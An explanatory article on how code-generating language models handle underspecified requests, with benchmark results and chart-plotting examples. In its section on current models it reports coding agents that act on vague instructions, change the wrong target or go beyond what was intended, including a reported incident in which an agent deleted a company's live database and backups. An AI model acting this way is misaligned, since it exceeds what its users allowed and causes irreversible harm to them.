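# Underspecified requests in code generation: choosing one interpretation or exploring several before writing code

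## Requests that leave programming decisions open

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from instructions in ordinary English. If someone types "Plot monthly sales by region", the model returns a few lines of Python that draw a chart when run. The request doesn't specify whether to use a line chart or a bar chart, a sum or an average, or one set of axes or several. The program has to be specific on each of these points, so the model's code settles every choice the user left open.

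An *underspecified request* is an instruction that omits at least one decision the code must settle. Each omitted choice is an *open decision*, and an *interpretation* is one way of settling all the open decisions in a request. The *intended interpretation* is the one the user wanted or would accept. *Automated Visualization Code Synthesis via Multi-Path Reasoning and Feedback-Driven Optimizations* (Seo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses "underspecification" in this sense, and its examples show that a request can sound complete but leave a good deal out. A person who asks for a broken-axis plot, which skips a stretch of the vertical scale, has probably not thought about panels, but the code typically needs two, with a shared horizontal axis and different vertical limits.

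### When two readings really differ

Taken literally, that definition covers every request anyone has ever made, because programs also need variable names and nobody specifies those. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give a stricter test. Take all the plausible interpretations of a request R, and let P(R) be the set of functions that programs written to those interpretations would compute. The request is ambiguous for code generation only when

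∃ f, g ∈ P(R) and an input x such that f(x) ≠ g(x).

In words, two plausible interpretations must give different outputs on at least one input. "Remove duplicates from a list" meets the test:

```python
def drop_repeated(xs):
    return [x for x in xs if xs.count(x) == 1]

def keep_first(xs):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))
```

A request to remove duplicates from a list can mean dropping every value that repeats or keeping one copy of each. Given `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, a function written for the first reading returns `[1, 3]`, and one written for the second returns `[1, 2, 3]`. A single input with different results is enough to make the request ambiguous. But both functions return the same result for `[1, 2, 3]`, so a programmer who tests only lists without repeats won't discover the ambiguity. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, also consider the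 set of programs that fit a request, and they require it to include the program the user intended.

The test has to be somewhat looser for charts, because changing only the shade of blue produces a different picture. The chart benchmark in *RSIV-Harness* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by requiring every open decision to have at least two alternatives that the data can support and that lead to distinguishable query results or charts. Someone still has to judge which alternatives a reasonable user might have meant.

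*Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) defines ambiguity quite differently, as the error a model makes on the user's wording minus the error it would make on the best reasonable wording of the same goal. If a model's programs fail 40% of the time on the original sentence and 10% of the time on an ideal rewrite, the ambiguity is 30 points, and the other 10 are errors the model would make anyway. Nobody knows the ideal rewrite, so İnan and colleagues approximate it by showing a language model the reference code, the reference image or the tests and asking for a better prompt. On this definition, the same sentence can be very ambiguous for one model and hardly ambiguous for another whose default choices match the user's. Yang and colleagues' test is better for counting interpretations, but the error-based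 measure is closer to what a user cares about, which is how often the code comes out wrong.

### Missing details, double meanings and indifference

A request can leave a decision open because a detail is missing, because the wording has two meanings, or because the user doesn't mind. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates missing details from double meanings by using several versions of the same task. One task is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version requests a suitable summary of the file, and the version with missing information identifies the file without stating what to produce. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and reserves "underspecification" for missing information that makes a task unsolvable. Missing information rarely makes a programming task unsolvable, since a model can nearly always fill the gap and produce code that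 runs. Both missing details and double meanings count as underspecification here, because the code has to implement one choice either way.

Across 20,160 runs, Huang and colleagues found that agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues, however, observed that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could let them notice the gap and ask. The set-up may partly explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues did not answer agents' questions, and an agent that stopped to wait for an answer had not finished its task.

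It is hard to tell from a request whether the user cares about a detail it omits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, use "underspecification" only for the omission of essential requirements, and they acknowledge that developers sometimes leave a behaviour unstated because they don't care about it. A request for a chart might not mention the legend's position because the user would accept any corner, or because the user needs it top left and forgot to say so.

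An agent's success without a missing detail also doesn't show that the user had no preference, because the agent may have guessed well. Pu and colleagues call an omission "benign" when repeated runs all succeed without the missing detail, but this describes the agent's defaults, not the user's preferences. Those defaults can be quite good. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, and found that models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones. But when a newer version of a model replaced an older one, drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

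### Four linguistic kinds of ambiguity

Yang, Hu and colleagues build Orchid, a benchmark of ambiguous programming tasks, around four kinds of ambiguity taken from the study of software requirements. The kinds differ in where the ambiguity occurs in the sentence.

| Kind | Where the trouble sits | Example request | Two ways to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | One word has several meanings | Keep the strings that contain a given "pattern" | Search for the literal text, or treat it as a regular expression |
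| Syntactic | The grammar allows two readings | Sort the list and return the unique elements in "it" | "It" is the sorted list, or the original one |
| Semantic | A phrase or sentence has several meanings | Remove duplicate occurrences | Drop every repeated value, or keep the first copy |
| Vagueness | A necessary detail is absent | Return the product of the digits | Multiply all the digits, or only the odd ones |

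The last row shows how much the formal test depends on what counts as "plausible". For 3526, multiplying all the digits gives 180 and multiplying the odd ones gives 15. The original task asked for the odd digits. Hardly anyone would guess that from the shortened sentence, and few readers would call it ambiguous. It counts as ambiguous only because somebody knows what the original said. Real requests are similar, because the user knows something the sentence leaves out, so careful reading can't recover every intended interpretation.

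A single request can be underspecified in several ways at once. "Plot monthly sales by region" is lexically ambiguous because "sales" could mean money or the number of transactions. It is also vague because it doesn't name a chart type.

### What chart requests leave out

People who built charting tools faced this problem before language models were writing the code. In *Inferencing Underspecified Natural Language Utterances in Visual Analysis*, Setlur, Tory and Djalali (2019) found in a study for the software company Tableau that nearly all typed requests were underspecified in some way. Their system handles four kinds of gap: details missing within a single operation, such as a sort; details missing between operations; chart types requested without enough data to draw them; and vague words such as "expensive".

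Narechania, Srinivasan and Stasko (2020), in *NL4DV*, class each reference in a query as explicit, ambiguous or implicit. "Create a histogram showing distribution of IMDB ratings" is fully explicit. "Visualize rating and budget" leaves the chart type implicit, and "rating" is ambiguous because it matches three columns in their film table. Sah, Mitra and colleagues (2024) describe a later version that runs on a language model in *Generating Analytic Specifications for Data Visualization from Natural Language Queries*. They call a query underspecified if it only implies the analysis or the chart type, and ambiguous if a word could refer to several columns. They prompt the model to return one chart per column for an ambiguous query. In *nvBench 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), queries normally have several correct answers, with 7,878 queries paired with 24,076 valid charts, about three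 per query.

These schemes suit tools that choose from a menu of charts. Plotting code has many more settings, and İnan and colleagues drew up their taxonomy for it. It has three categories:

- *Semantic ambiguity* comes from the wording. "Grouped histogram" and "regular matplotlib style plot" can each mean more than one thing (Matplotlib is Python's standard plotting library).
- *Presupposition* is reliance on a default that the request doesn't state. One instruction is to keep a plot in blue, and the reference code contains no colour setting because the library draws in blue anyway.
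- *Underspecification*, in a narrower sense than the one used above, covers settings and functions that depart from the defaults and that the request describes partly or not at all. The subtypes are colour, distance ("enough" space between axes), marker shape, size, location, label, line style and choice of function, since two different Matplotlib functions will draw a heat map.

İnan and colleagues applied these labels to 155 plotting problems from DS-1000, a set of data-science questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They found that 57% of the problems fell into at least one category, although DS-1000's creators describe them as unambiguous. Of those, 73.8% showed underspecification, 23.8% semantic ambiguity and 11.9% presupposition, with some problems in more than one category. The labels are partly subjective. On a sample of 25 questions, the annotators reached a kappa of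 0.587, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the missing details are also impossible to guess, such as a chart title that appears in the reference code but not in the request.

*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 types of ambiguity in its requests for business charts. Sum versus count accounts for 13% and total versus average for 12%, while the choice of chart type accounts for 5%. The researchers planted these ambiguities themselves, so the shares don't show how common each type is in real requests.

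The best evidence on requests from the public comes from *Collecting and Characterizing Natural Language Utterances for Specifying Data Visualizations* (Srinivasan, Nyapathy and colleagues, 2021), in which 102 people saw finished charts and were asked what they would type to get them. Only 339 of the 814 requests named a chart type. Of the 570 requests for charts that involved some aggregation, 97 contained no hint of which one. Real requests probably omit more, since the participants could see the chart they were describing and the researchers discarded responses too incomplete to identify it. When the researchers ran the requests through NL4DV, a tool that generates charts from natural language, some of its charts differed from the originals purely because of its defaults. For example, if a request didn't specify an aggregation, NL4DV could plot a mean when the participant had been looking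 at a sum.

### Twelve programs for one request

The same thing can happen with "Plot monthly sales by region". Suppose the user has a table with three columns, date, region and revenue, in which each row is one sale. With pandas, Python's usual library for tables, the program takes two statements:

```python
monthly = df.groupby([df["date"].dt.to_period("M"), "region"])["revenue"].sum().unstack()
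monthly.plot(kind="line", subplots=False)
```

The first statement adds up the revenue for each month and region, and the second plots the totals. Changing `line` to `bar` or `area` changes the chart type, changing `sum` to `mean` plots the average sale instead of the total, and changing `False` to `True` gives each region its own panel. Three chart types, two aggregations and two layouts make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 programs, all of which run without error on ordinary sales data.

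Charts of total revenue and charts of average sale can rank the regions in opposite orders. Suppose that in January the North region made three sales, worth 100, 100 and 400, and the South made one, worth 500. The North is ahead in total revenue, 600 to 500, but the South is ahead in average sale, 500 to 200. One of the twelve charts is misleading because it stacks the regions' average sales in a single-panel area chart. The stack would have a height of 700 for January, which is neither the total revenue nor the average sale.

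How many of the twelve are right depends on who asked. A manager who wants to compare total revenue on one set of axes, and would take either lines or bars, accepts 2 of them. A colleague who needs totals and doesn't care about the rest accepts 6. The count rises from twelve to 36 if "sales" may also mean the number of transactions and "monthly" may also mean all Januaries combined across years.

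### Five responses and the basic measures

Richter and Papadakis observe that a human developer with an unclear task can ask questions, explore alternatives or commit to one interpretation. For a language model, these options can be divided into five. The model can write one program immediately, or reason through a single plan first. It can answer the same prompt several times, so that the user or an automatic check can choose among the results, or it can list distinct interpretations and write a program for each. It can also ask the user what the request means.

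In *single-pass generation*, a language model writes one program directly from the request, with no separate planning or revision. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called *sampling*, and it means the same prompt can produce a different program the next time.

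*Temperature* controls how much the draws vary. The model divides each token's score z by the temperature T before turning it into a probability, so the probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that at temperature 1 the model would write `sum` 70% of the time and `mean` 30%. At temperature 0.2, the setting Seo and colleagues used, the same scores give `sum` about 98.6% and `mean` about 1.4%. The lower temperature makes the output steadier, which helps if the user wanted a sum, but a user who wanted averages would rarely get them.

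The simplest measure of success is the *executable rate*, the share of generated programs that run without error. It is 100% for the twelve sales charts, but it doesn't measure whether anyone got the chart they wanted. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all the tests. Real models don't pick evenly among the twelve charts, but if one did, its chance of passing a test for what the manager wanted would be 2 in 12, or about 17%.

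Researchers often estimate pass@1 by generating many programs per task and averaging the results. İnan and colleagues generated 30 for each plotting problem. Without any dialogue, 20 of the 30 programs passed (0.667) for a request to highlight part of the horizontal axis in red, and none passed for a request to draw "a full line" between two points. An average can hide different kinds of reliability. Huang and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds once in three runs on every task has the same mean success as one that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts works, favours the first system, while a measure that requires success in every run favours the second.

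Pass@1 is also poorly suited to underspecified requests because its tests encode one interpretation. Richter and Papadakis describe a beginner's exercise that asks for the maximum value in a list of integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that returned the largest number. The tests checked for the largest integer, so the program failed, although it fits the instruction at least as well as the official answer. Chart benchmarks have the same problem when they rely on a *Plot Score*, a 0–100 rating by an image-reading model of how closely a chart matches a reference picture. With a single reference per request, a good bar chart can lose points because the reference is a line chart.

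## Writing one program straight away

The simplest response to "Plot monthly sales by region" is to write the program. In single-pass generation, the model settles the chart type, the aggregation and the layout as it writes, and nothing in the output marks them as choices. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁ to tₙ:

P(program | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

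The probability of each token depends on everything written so far. Until the model writes `.sum()`, totals and averages are both possible. After that, the rest of the program will usually fit totals, down to an axis label such as "Total revenue", and no later step revises the choice.

Some decisions come from a library's defaults rather than from anything the model writes. If the model writes `monthly.plot()` with no arguments, pandas draws lines on a single set of axes by default. A user who reads the code to check the chart type and layout will find no mention of either.

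The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code, which makes common solutions likely, and later training on graded answers changes these probabilities. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) reports that models systematically favor certain libraries and languages, and warns that non-experts may trust those defaults too readily.

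Models can produce a familiar solution even when the request barely describes it or asks for something else. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) took 50 problems from the programming-practice site LeetCode, removed the examples and constraints, and then deleted the remaining description step by step. With 90% of the text gone by the paper's count, models still passed the original tests about 85% of the time if the function kept its descriptive name, and 65% of the time if it had a neutral name. When word swaps changed the task, such as "max" for "min", 46% of the programs still passed the tests for the old task. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so this effect is probably weaker for requests about private data, such as somebody's sales table.

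### When the usual choice is a good bet

Suppose 70% of the people who type the sales request want totals and 30% want averages, and the model assigns the same probabilities to the two interpretations. A program that always uses totals satisfies 70% of them. Choosing at random in the same proportions satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If the model can write only one program and knows nothing else about the user, the most common interpretation is the best choice. Writing one program is also fast and takes little compute, and a user who dislikes the chart can ask for another.

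Stating every requirement has drawbacks too. Yang, Shi and colleagues, who found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements by default, also found that models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts without being told to, so much of what developers write may be redundant. Adding requirements can also make models less likely to follow the others. GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3.3 followed a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o followed them 85.0% of the time and Llama 79.7%. Automatically searching for which requirements to state improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by 41–45%. The main tasks didn't involve writing code, but the researchers also tried a website-building prompt. The output from a 121-token version met 47.4% of the requirements, compared with 44.1% for the 431-token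 original.

The more decisions a request leaves open, the less likely a single program is to match what the user wants. If the default suits the user 90% of the time on each of five independent decisions, it suits them on all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Some wrong defaults are also hard to notice. A user who wanted a line chart will notice if they get a bar chart, but a chart of average sales looks much like a chart of total sales.

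### The same tasks with and without ambiguity

Orchid, a benchmark by Yang, Hu and colleagues, measures how often models miss the intended interpretation of an ambiguously worded task. It starts from 1,304 clear Python tasks, of which 164 are short exercises from HumanEval+ and 1,140 are BigCodeBench tasks that use a wider range of software libraries. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote four variants of each task, one for each kind of ambiguity. A second step checked that each variant read naturally, had the right kind of ambiguity and could lead to different code, and sent failures back for up to five attempts. A third step wrote out the competing interpretations.

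People then checked and corrected all 1,312 variants of 328 tasks one by one, which took more than 246 hours. The other 3,904 variants didn't get this check, and Yang, Hu and colleagues report the results for those variants separately.

Six models wrote five programs for every original task and every variant, and each program had to pass the original task's tests. Ambiguity lowered pass@1 by 7.22 percentage points on average. The table gives each model's drop in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of ambiguity.

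| Model | Released | HumanEval+ (164 tasks) | BigCodeBench, checked (164) | BigCodeBench, unchecked (976) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 7.8 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| CodeLlama-34B | August 2023 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | September 2024 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

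The average fall is due mostly to GPT-4 and is about 4.2 points without it. GPT-4 had the largest single fall, 32.35 points, on semantic ambiguity in the unchecked tasks. Its losses on BigCodeBench were oddly similar, between 27 and 32 points for every kind of ambiguity. An unclear pronoun and a missing requirement are unlikely to lower scores equally, so some of that loss may come from a shared feature of the rewritten prompts, such as their format. Claude 3.5's high figure on HumanEval+ comes mostly from syntactic ambiguity, which lowered its score there by 31.10 points. On the checked BigCodeBench tasks, the same kind of ambiguity raised its score by 0.24 points.

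Vagueness did the most harm on HumanEval+ for every model except Claude 3.5, while semantic ambiguity did the most harm to all six models on the unchecked BigCodeBench tasks. Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that highly advanced models suffer most, but that conclusion depends heavily on GPT-4's results. DeepSeek-R1, the newest of the six and the only one they class as a reasoning model, lost 3.7 points on average. CodeLlama's small losses on BigCodeBench mean little, because it passed only about 6% of those tasks to begin with.

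These figures measure agreement with the original task, so in the earlier example a program that multiplies all the digits counts as a failure, even though it fits the wording of the request.

### How much the missing detail matters

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses. They had GPT-4 rewrite the tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python problems, to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the rewrites and corrected the poor ones. On HumanEval, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 73.8% to 45.1% with incomplete descriptions, 34.8% with ambiguous ones and 6.7% with contradictory ones. Contradictory descriptions are a separate problem from underspecification, since no program can meet two incompatible demands.

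The code nearly always ran. On HumanEval, GPT-4's code ran 98% of the time for both the original and the incomplete descriptions, and 99% for the ambiguous ones. Users therefore can't rely on error messages to show that the model has chosen the wrong interpretation.

The loss depends a lot on how hard the rewritten descriptions are to interpret. One ambiguous rewrite calls a triangular prism a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", which few people would say, and the resulting program computes the area of a triangle instead of a volume. On essentially the same 164 problems, GPT-4 lost 28.7 points with the incomplete descriptions by Larbi and colleagues but 12.6 with Orchid's vague ones. Neither number can serve as a general estimate of the loss from underspecification.

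*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) varies the amount of detail more gradually. Its PartialOrderEval method measures how pass@1 changes as prompts become more detailed. For each task, GPT-4.1 wrote a very detailed prompt, given the reference solution. The researchers then made shorter versions by summarising this prompt to between 10 and 200 words, sampling its paragraphs or cutting blocks of sentences. Each task had 41 prompts, including the shortest and longest versions.

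On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B passed 28.0% of tasks with only the function's name and inputs, 79.9% with a 50-word description, and 86.0% with 100 words, the same as with the full prompt. On ParEval, a set of scientific-computing tasks, added detail kept helping beyond 100 words. On the tasks that use OpenMP, a standard way of spreading a program's work over several processor cores, the score rose from 48.3% with no description to 80.0% with 200 words and 96.7% with the full prompt. The score with the original ParEval prompts was 66.7%.

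Part of this gain resulted from how the prompts were written, because Zi and colleagues revised or regenerated any full prompt on which that same model scored below 80%. The detailed prompts also specify both what the user wants, through input formats and edge cases, and how to write the program, through step-by-step instructions. A model can fail a fully specified task because it is too hard, so the rise on ParEval doesn't show how much of the problem was underspecification.

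### When removing detail helps

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* that a less precise prompt can produce better code. They tested ten models on HumanEval and on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming tasks. They changed each problem description in three ways: deleting one explicit constraint, replacing precise words and names with vaguer ones, and adding typing and formatting errors.

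Deleting a constraint lowered pass@1 by 11.8 points on average on HumanEval but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. A HumanEval problem is usually a sentence or two, while a LiveCodeBench problem has a long description, input and output formats, limits on the values and several worked examples. When one of these parts loses a detail, another often still supplies it. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of "distinct positive integers" in which no two elements add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", the worked examples still point to the intended answer.

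The small average change on LiveCodeBench is the net result of many changes in both directions. After a constraint was deleted, an average of 38.7 problems per model went from passing to failing, and 29.4 went from failing to passing. On HumanEval, the corresponding figures were 24.0 and 4.7.

Akli and colleagues concluded from reading the cases that improved that some details had triggered a memorised but wrong solution. One problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network that has no loops. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between any two cities. The original description allowed roads up to 10⁹ long, and a nearby note warned about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store). The model's program subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest route. In the sample network, the roads add up to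 9, the longest road is 4 and the longest route is 7, so the program printed 18 − 4 = 14 instead of 18 − 7 = 11. After the researchers deleted the limit on road length, the model wrote the correct program.

Among the problems that improved after a deletion, they attributed 39% to constraints that had led the model to read the input in the wrong format and 35% to constraints that had led it to the wrong algorithm. These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading programs after the fact, and almost any change of wording will change whether some borderline programs are correct.

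The deletions that helped also usually left the model with no new decisions to make. Of the 27 problems that improved for at least two models after losing a constraint, 20 had lost a limit on the size or range of the input. A limit on the length of a road, for example, doesn't change what the program should compute, so the prompt still has one interpretation without it. The study is good evidence that extra detail can mislead a model, but much weaker evidence about requests like "Plot monthly sales by region", where nothing else in the prompt settles what was left out.

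### Why a correct default can still fail

A default that suits the user today may be lost when the model changes. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that accuracy dropped by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May 2024 version.

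Changes elsewhere in the prompt also affect whether the code meets an unstated requirement. Across different prompts, accuracy on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than double the figure for a stated one. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the figures were 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. So a developer who edits one instruction can lose an unrelated behaviour, and since nobody wrote that behaviour down, there is probably no test for it.

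Defaults can also depend on the data. Suppose the South region has no sales in March but the North does. The two-line program from the previous section produces no March value for the South. Pandas leaves a gap in a line chart but treats the missing value as zero in a bar chart. The user may have been happy with the line chart for a year before the first month without sales, and may then mistake the gap for missing data.

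An unnoticed mistake does more harm when someone builds on the program. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, with each request starting from the code the agent had left after the previous one. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Models asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct were right 53% of the time. These requests were fully specified, so the study shows how silent errors affect later work, but not how often underspecification causes them.

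### Whether the losses persist in current models

Orchid's models date from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The study by Akli and colleagues includes two somewhat newer models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Both solved about 96% of the original HumanEval problems but scored 9.7 points lower when a constraint was missing.

The gap is far larger on whole software projects. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Working from the client's incomplete first request, with no chance to ask questions, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed all the tests on 6% of the tasks. With the complete requirements, it did so on 75%. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 71%. Unlike single-pass generation, these agents can run and revise their code, but they can't learn what the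 client wanted by running it. Some of the missing details concern how to start the software and what its output should look like, and a wrong guess about those can make an otherwise correct program fail a test.

Current models are also poor at spotting gaps in a request. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 163 real cases in which a description of a research method left out or muddled something a programmer needed. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 9.6% at finding and classifying the problem. Its accuracy was 40.5% when it only had to find the problem, so the strict scoring explains part of the low figure. Supplying the missing information raised the share of descriptions that were ready to implement from 14% to 98%.

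An agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions will usually go ahead with the task. When Huang and colleagues left a constraint out of the instructions, 77.5% of runs finished the task but broke the constraint. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 instructions for running and maintaining software systems, most of them vague about the action, its target or its setting. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted changed the wrong thing or did more than the user had intended. Most of the wrong-target errors came from instructions that didn't clearly identify the target. Agents were almost as ready to act when there were signs that a mistake could do serious damage.

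Writing one program straight away is much easier to justify when the result is a chart, which the user can look at and replace, than when the program takes an action that nobody can undo. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment. The instruction didn't confine it to that environment, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups.

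## Reasoning through one plan before writing code

A model can write out how it will meet the request before it writes the program. In *chain-of-thought*, the model writes reasoning steps before its answer. It may do so because it was prompted to, or because it is a *reasoning model*, which has had extra training in working through problems this way. Because the steps come first, they affect the code.

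Planning could help with an underspecified request in two places. Leaving aside programs that are right by accident,

P(success) = P(intended interpretation) × P(correct program | intended interpretation)

If a model picks the intended interpretation 70% of the time and then writes a correct program 80% of the time, it succeeds on 56% of requests. If planning raises the 80% to 95%, the model succeeds on 66.5%. Its success rate can't exceed 70% unless planning also changes which interpretation it picks, which could raise or lower that limit.

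### A plan that averages the sales

Given "Plot monthly sales by region" and a table of individual sales, a model might write this plan:

1. Each row is one sale, so group the rows by month and region.
2. Some regions have many more sales than others, so average the revenue in each group to make the regions comparable.
3. Put the months in order and draw one line per region.
4. Label the vertical axis "Average revenue per sale".

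The code follows easily:

```python
monthly = df.groupby([df["date"].dt.to_period("M"), "region"])["revenue"].mean().unstack()
monthly.plot(kind="line", ylabel="Average revenue per sale")
```

Each step sounds sensible, but the second specifies the average without mentioning the total. In the earlier January example, this chart puts the South ahead, so a manager who wanted totals gets the regions in the wrong order. The later steps follow from that choice, as in single-pass generation.

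The plan does make the mistake easier to catch. A manager who can't read pandas can still read "average the revenue" and object before the model writes any code. That only works if someone reads the plan, which they can't do if the tool shows only the chart. The plan also omits some decisions, such as whether to use separate panels, which is left to the pandas default. Checking the code against the plan won't catch the mistake, since the program computes exactly what step 2 describes.

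### Chat2VIS: guiding text around the request

Some plotting systems give the model more structure than an instruction to think step by step. *Chat2VIS* (Maddigan and Susnjak, 2023) puts the user's request in a fixed template of text followed by code. The text lists the table's columns and their data types. It also lists the values in any text column with fewer than 20 distinct ones, so the prompt would include the names of the regions but not the individual revenues. It then gives instructions about axis labels and the title, the Python version and finally the request itself. The code imports the plotting libraries, sets up a single chart of a fixed size and copies the table into a variable. The model continues the script from there. Chat2VIS then adds the template's code to the start of the model's output and runs the combined script.

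For the sales request, the frame would set the layout to a single set of axes, which cuts the twelve possible programs to six. The model would still have to choose the chart type and the aggregation.

Maddigan and Susnjak gave three OpenAI models the request "Show debt and earnings for Public and Private colleges". GPT-3 drew a scatter plot of individual colleges, Codex drew bars of the average debt and earnings, and ChatGPT drew box plots of the distributions. The frame helped all three find the right column, unhelpfully named "Control", because it listed "public" and "private" among the column's values, but it didn't lead them to the same chart. When the whole request was "tomatoes", all three plotted the Rotten Tomatoes ratings from a table of films, again in three different ways.

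Maddigan and Susnjak conclude from six case studies, which they judged by eye, that the method is reliable even for highly underspecified requests. The models could find something relevant to plot, but nobody had recorded which of the three college charts a user wanted, so the case studies can't show whether the models chose the right one.

### MatPlotAgent: expand, write, revise

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MatPlotAgent*, add a written plan and two kinds of revision. Their system works as follows:

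1. A language model rewrites the request as detailed instructions, covering which libraries to import, which functions to call, how to set each parameter and how to prepare the data. This is *query expansion*.
2. The same model writes a program from the instructions.
3. The system runs the program. If it crashes, the model receives the error message and corrects the code, up to three times.
4. A vision-language model looks at the draft chart alongside the user's request and suggests changes.
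5. The first model revises the program accordingly.

Query expansion makes a request more precise by having the model add details the user left out. To write instructions that set every parameter of every function, the model has to choose an aggregation, so it turns "Plot monthly sales by region" into a full description of one chart. That description doesn't show which details the user asked for and which the model added.

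The visual step can fix problems that are hard to spot in code, such as overlapping text in one example by Yang, Zhou and colleagues. This step accounted for 7.7 of the 12.3 points that the full system added to GPT-4's Plot Score, whereas just telling models to reason step by step lowered the score for six of seven. But annotators had edited the test requests to remove ambiguity, so the gain is evidence that the system makes better charts from clear requests.

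### Why revision fixes faults more readily than interpretations

Revision depends on a sign that something is wrong, such as an error message or visibly overlapping labels. A chart of average sales gives no such sign when the user wanted totals, because the vision-language model can only compare the chart with the request, and "monthly sales by region" fits averages about as well as totals. Further rounds don't help much, because each one relies on the same incomplete request.

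If the user had written "total monthly sales", the same check could catch the mistake, because the axis label would contradict the request. So revision can correct an interpretation when the request contains evidence against it. Seo and colleagues object that MatPlotAgent makes local corrections and does not address larger questions of meaning. They were promoting a rival system, but their objection follows from the limited information available to the visual step.

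Current tools are similarly better at writing code that runs than at producing charts with the right content. *VisCodeBench* (2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and an older charting system called LIDA with several models. The strong systems could usually produce a chart that ran, but none reproduced the reference data well. Some mismatches are probably calculation errors and others different interpretations of the request, but the benchmark's overall results don't separate the two.

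More elaborate self-checking can also make results worse. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) compared prompts that asked only for a verdict on a program with prompts that also asked for an explanation and a fix. The longer prompts lowered accuracy by about 20 to 40 percentage points.

### BeSpec: correcting the specification

Xu, Wang and colleagues argue in *BeSpec* (July 2026) that if a model has misread the task, better planning and repair only help it "implement its mistaken interpretation more effectively". Their system revises a written specification of the task and generates new code from it.

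One of their examples is a contest problem about erasing numbers from a sequence. A player may erase the number in position i if it isn't divisible by i + 1, and the program must print whether the player can erase them all. The short version of the problem leaves out whether the remaining numbers move up after each erasure. Given [1, 3], the player can erase the 1, because it isn't divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, it is tested against 2, so the player can erase it and the answer is YES. If the 3 stays in position 2, it is tested against 3, so the player can't erase it and the answer is NO.

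BeSpec handles such a problem in five steps:

1. The model turns the problem into numbered clauses. Each clause contains one requirement, and none describes an algorithm.
2. The model predicts how a correct program should behave and writes the predictions as small Python checks, each tied to a clause. One check might require the output to be YES or NO, and another might test whether the numbers move up.
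3. The model writes a pool of programs, 20 in the main experiments, and BeSpec runs them on inputs without known answers.
4. When a program and a check disagree, BeSpec looks for evidence about which is right. It starts with any worked examples in the problem, then looks at whether the programs that reproduce those examples agree. If that doesn't settle it, another call to a model compares the competing behaviours with the original problem.
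5. If the cause is a missing or unclear clause, the model rewrites the specification and generates new programs, for up to three rounds. A coding mistake leaves the specification alone but counts against that program in the final selection.

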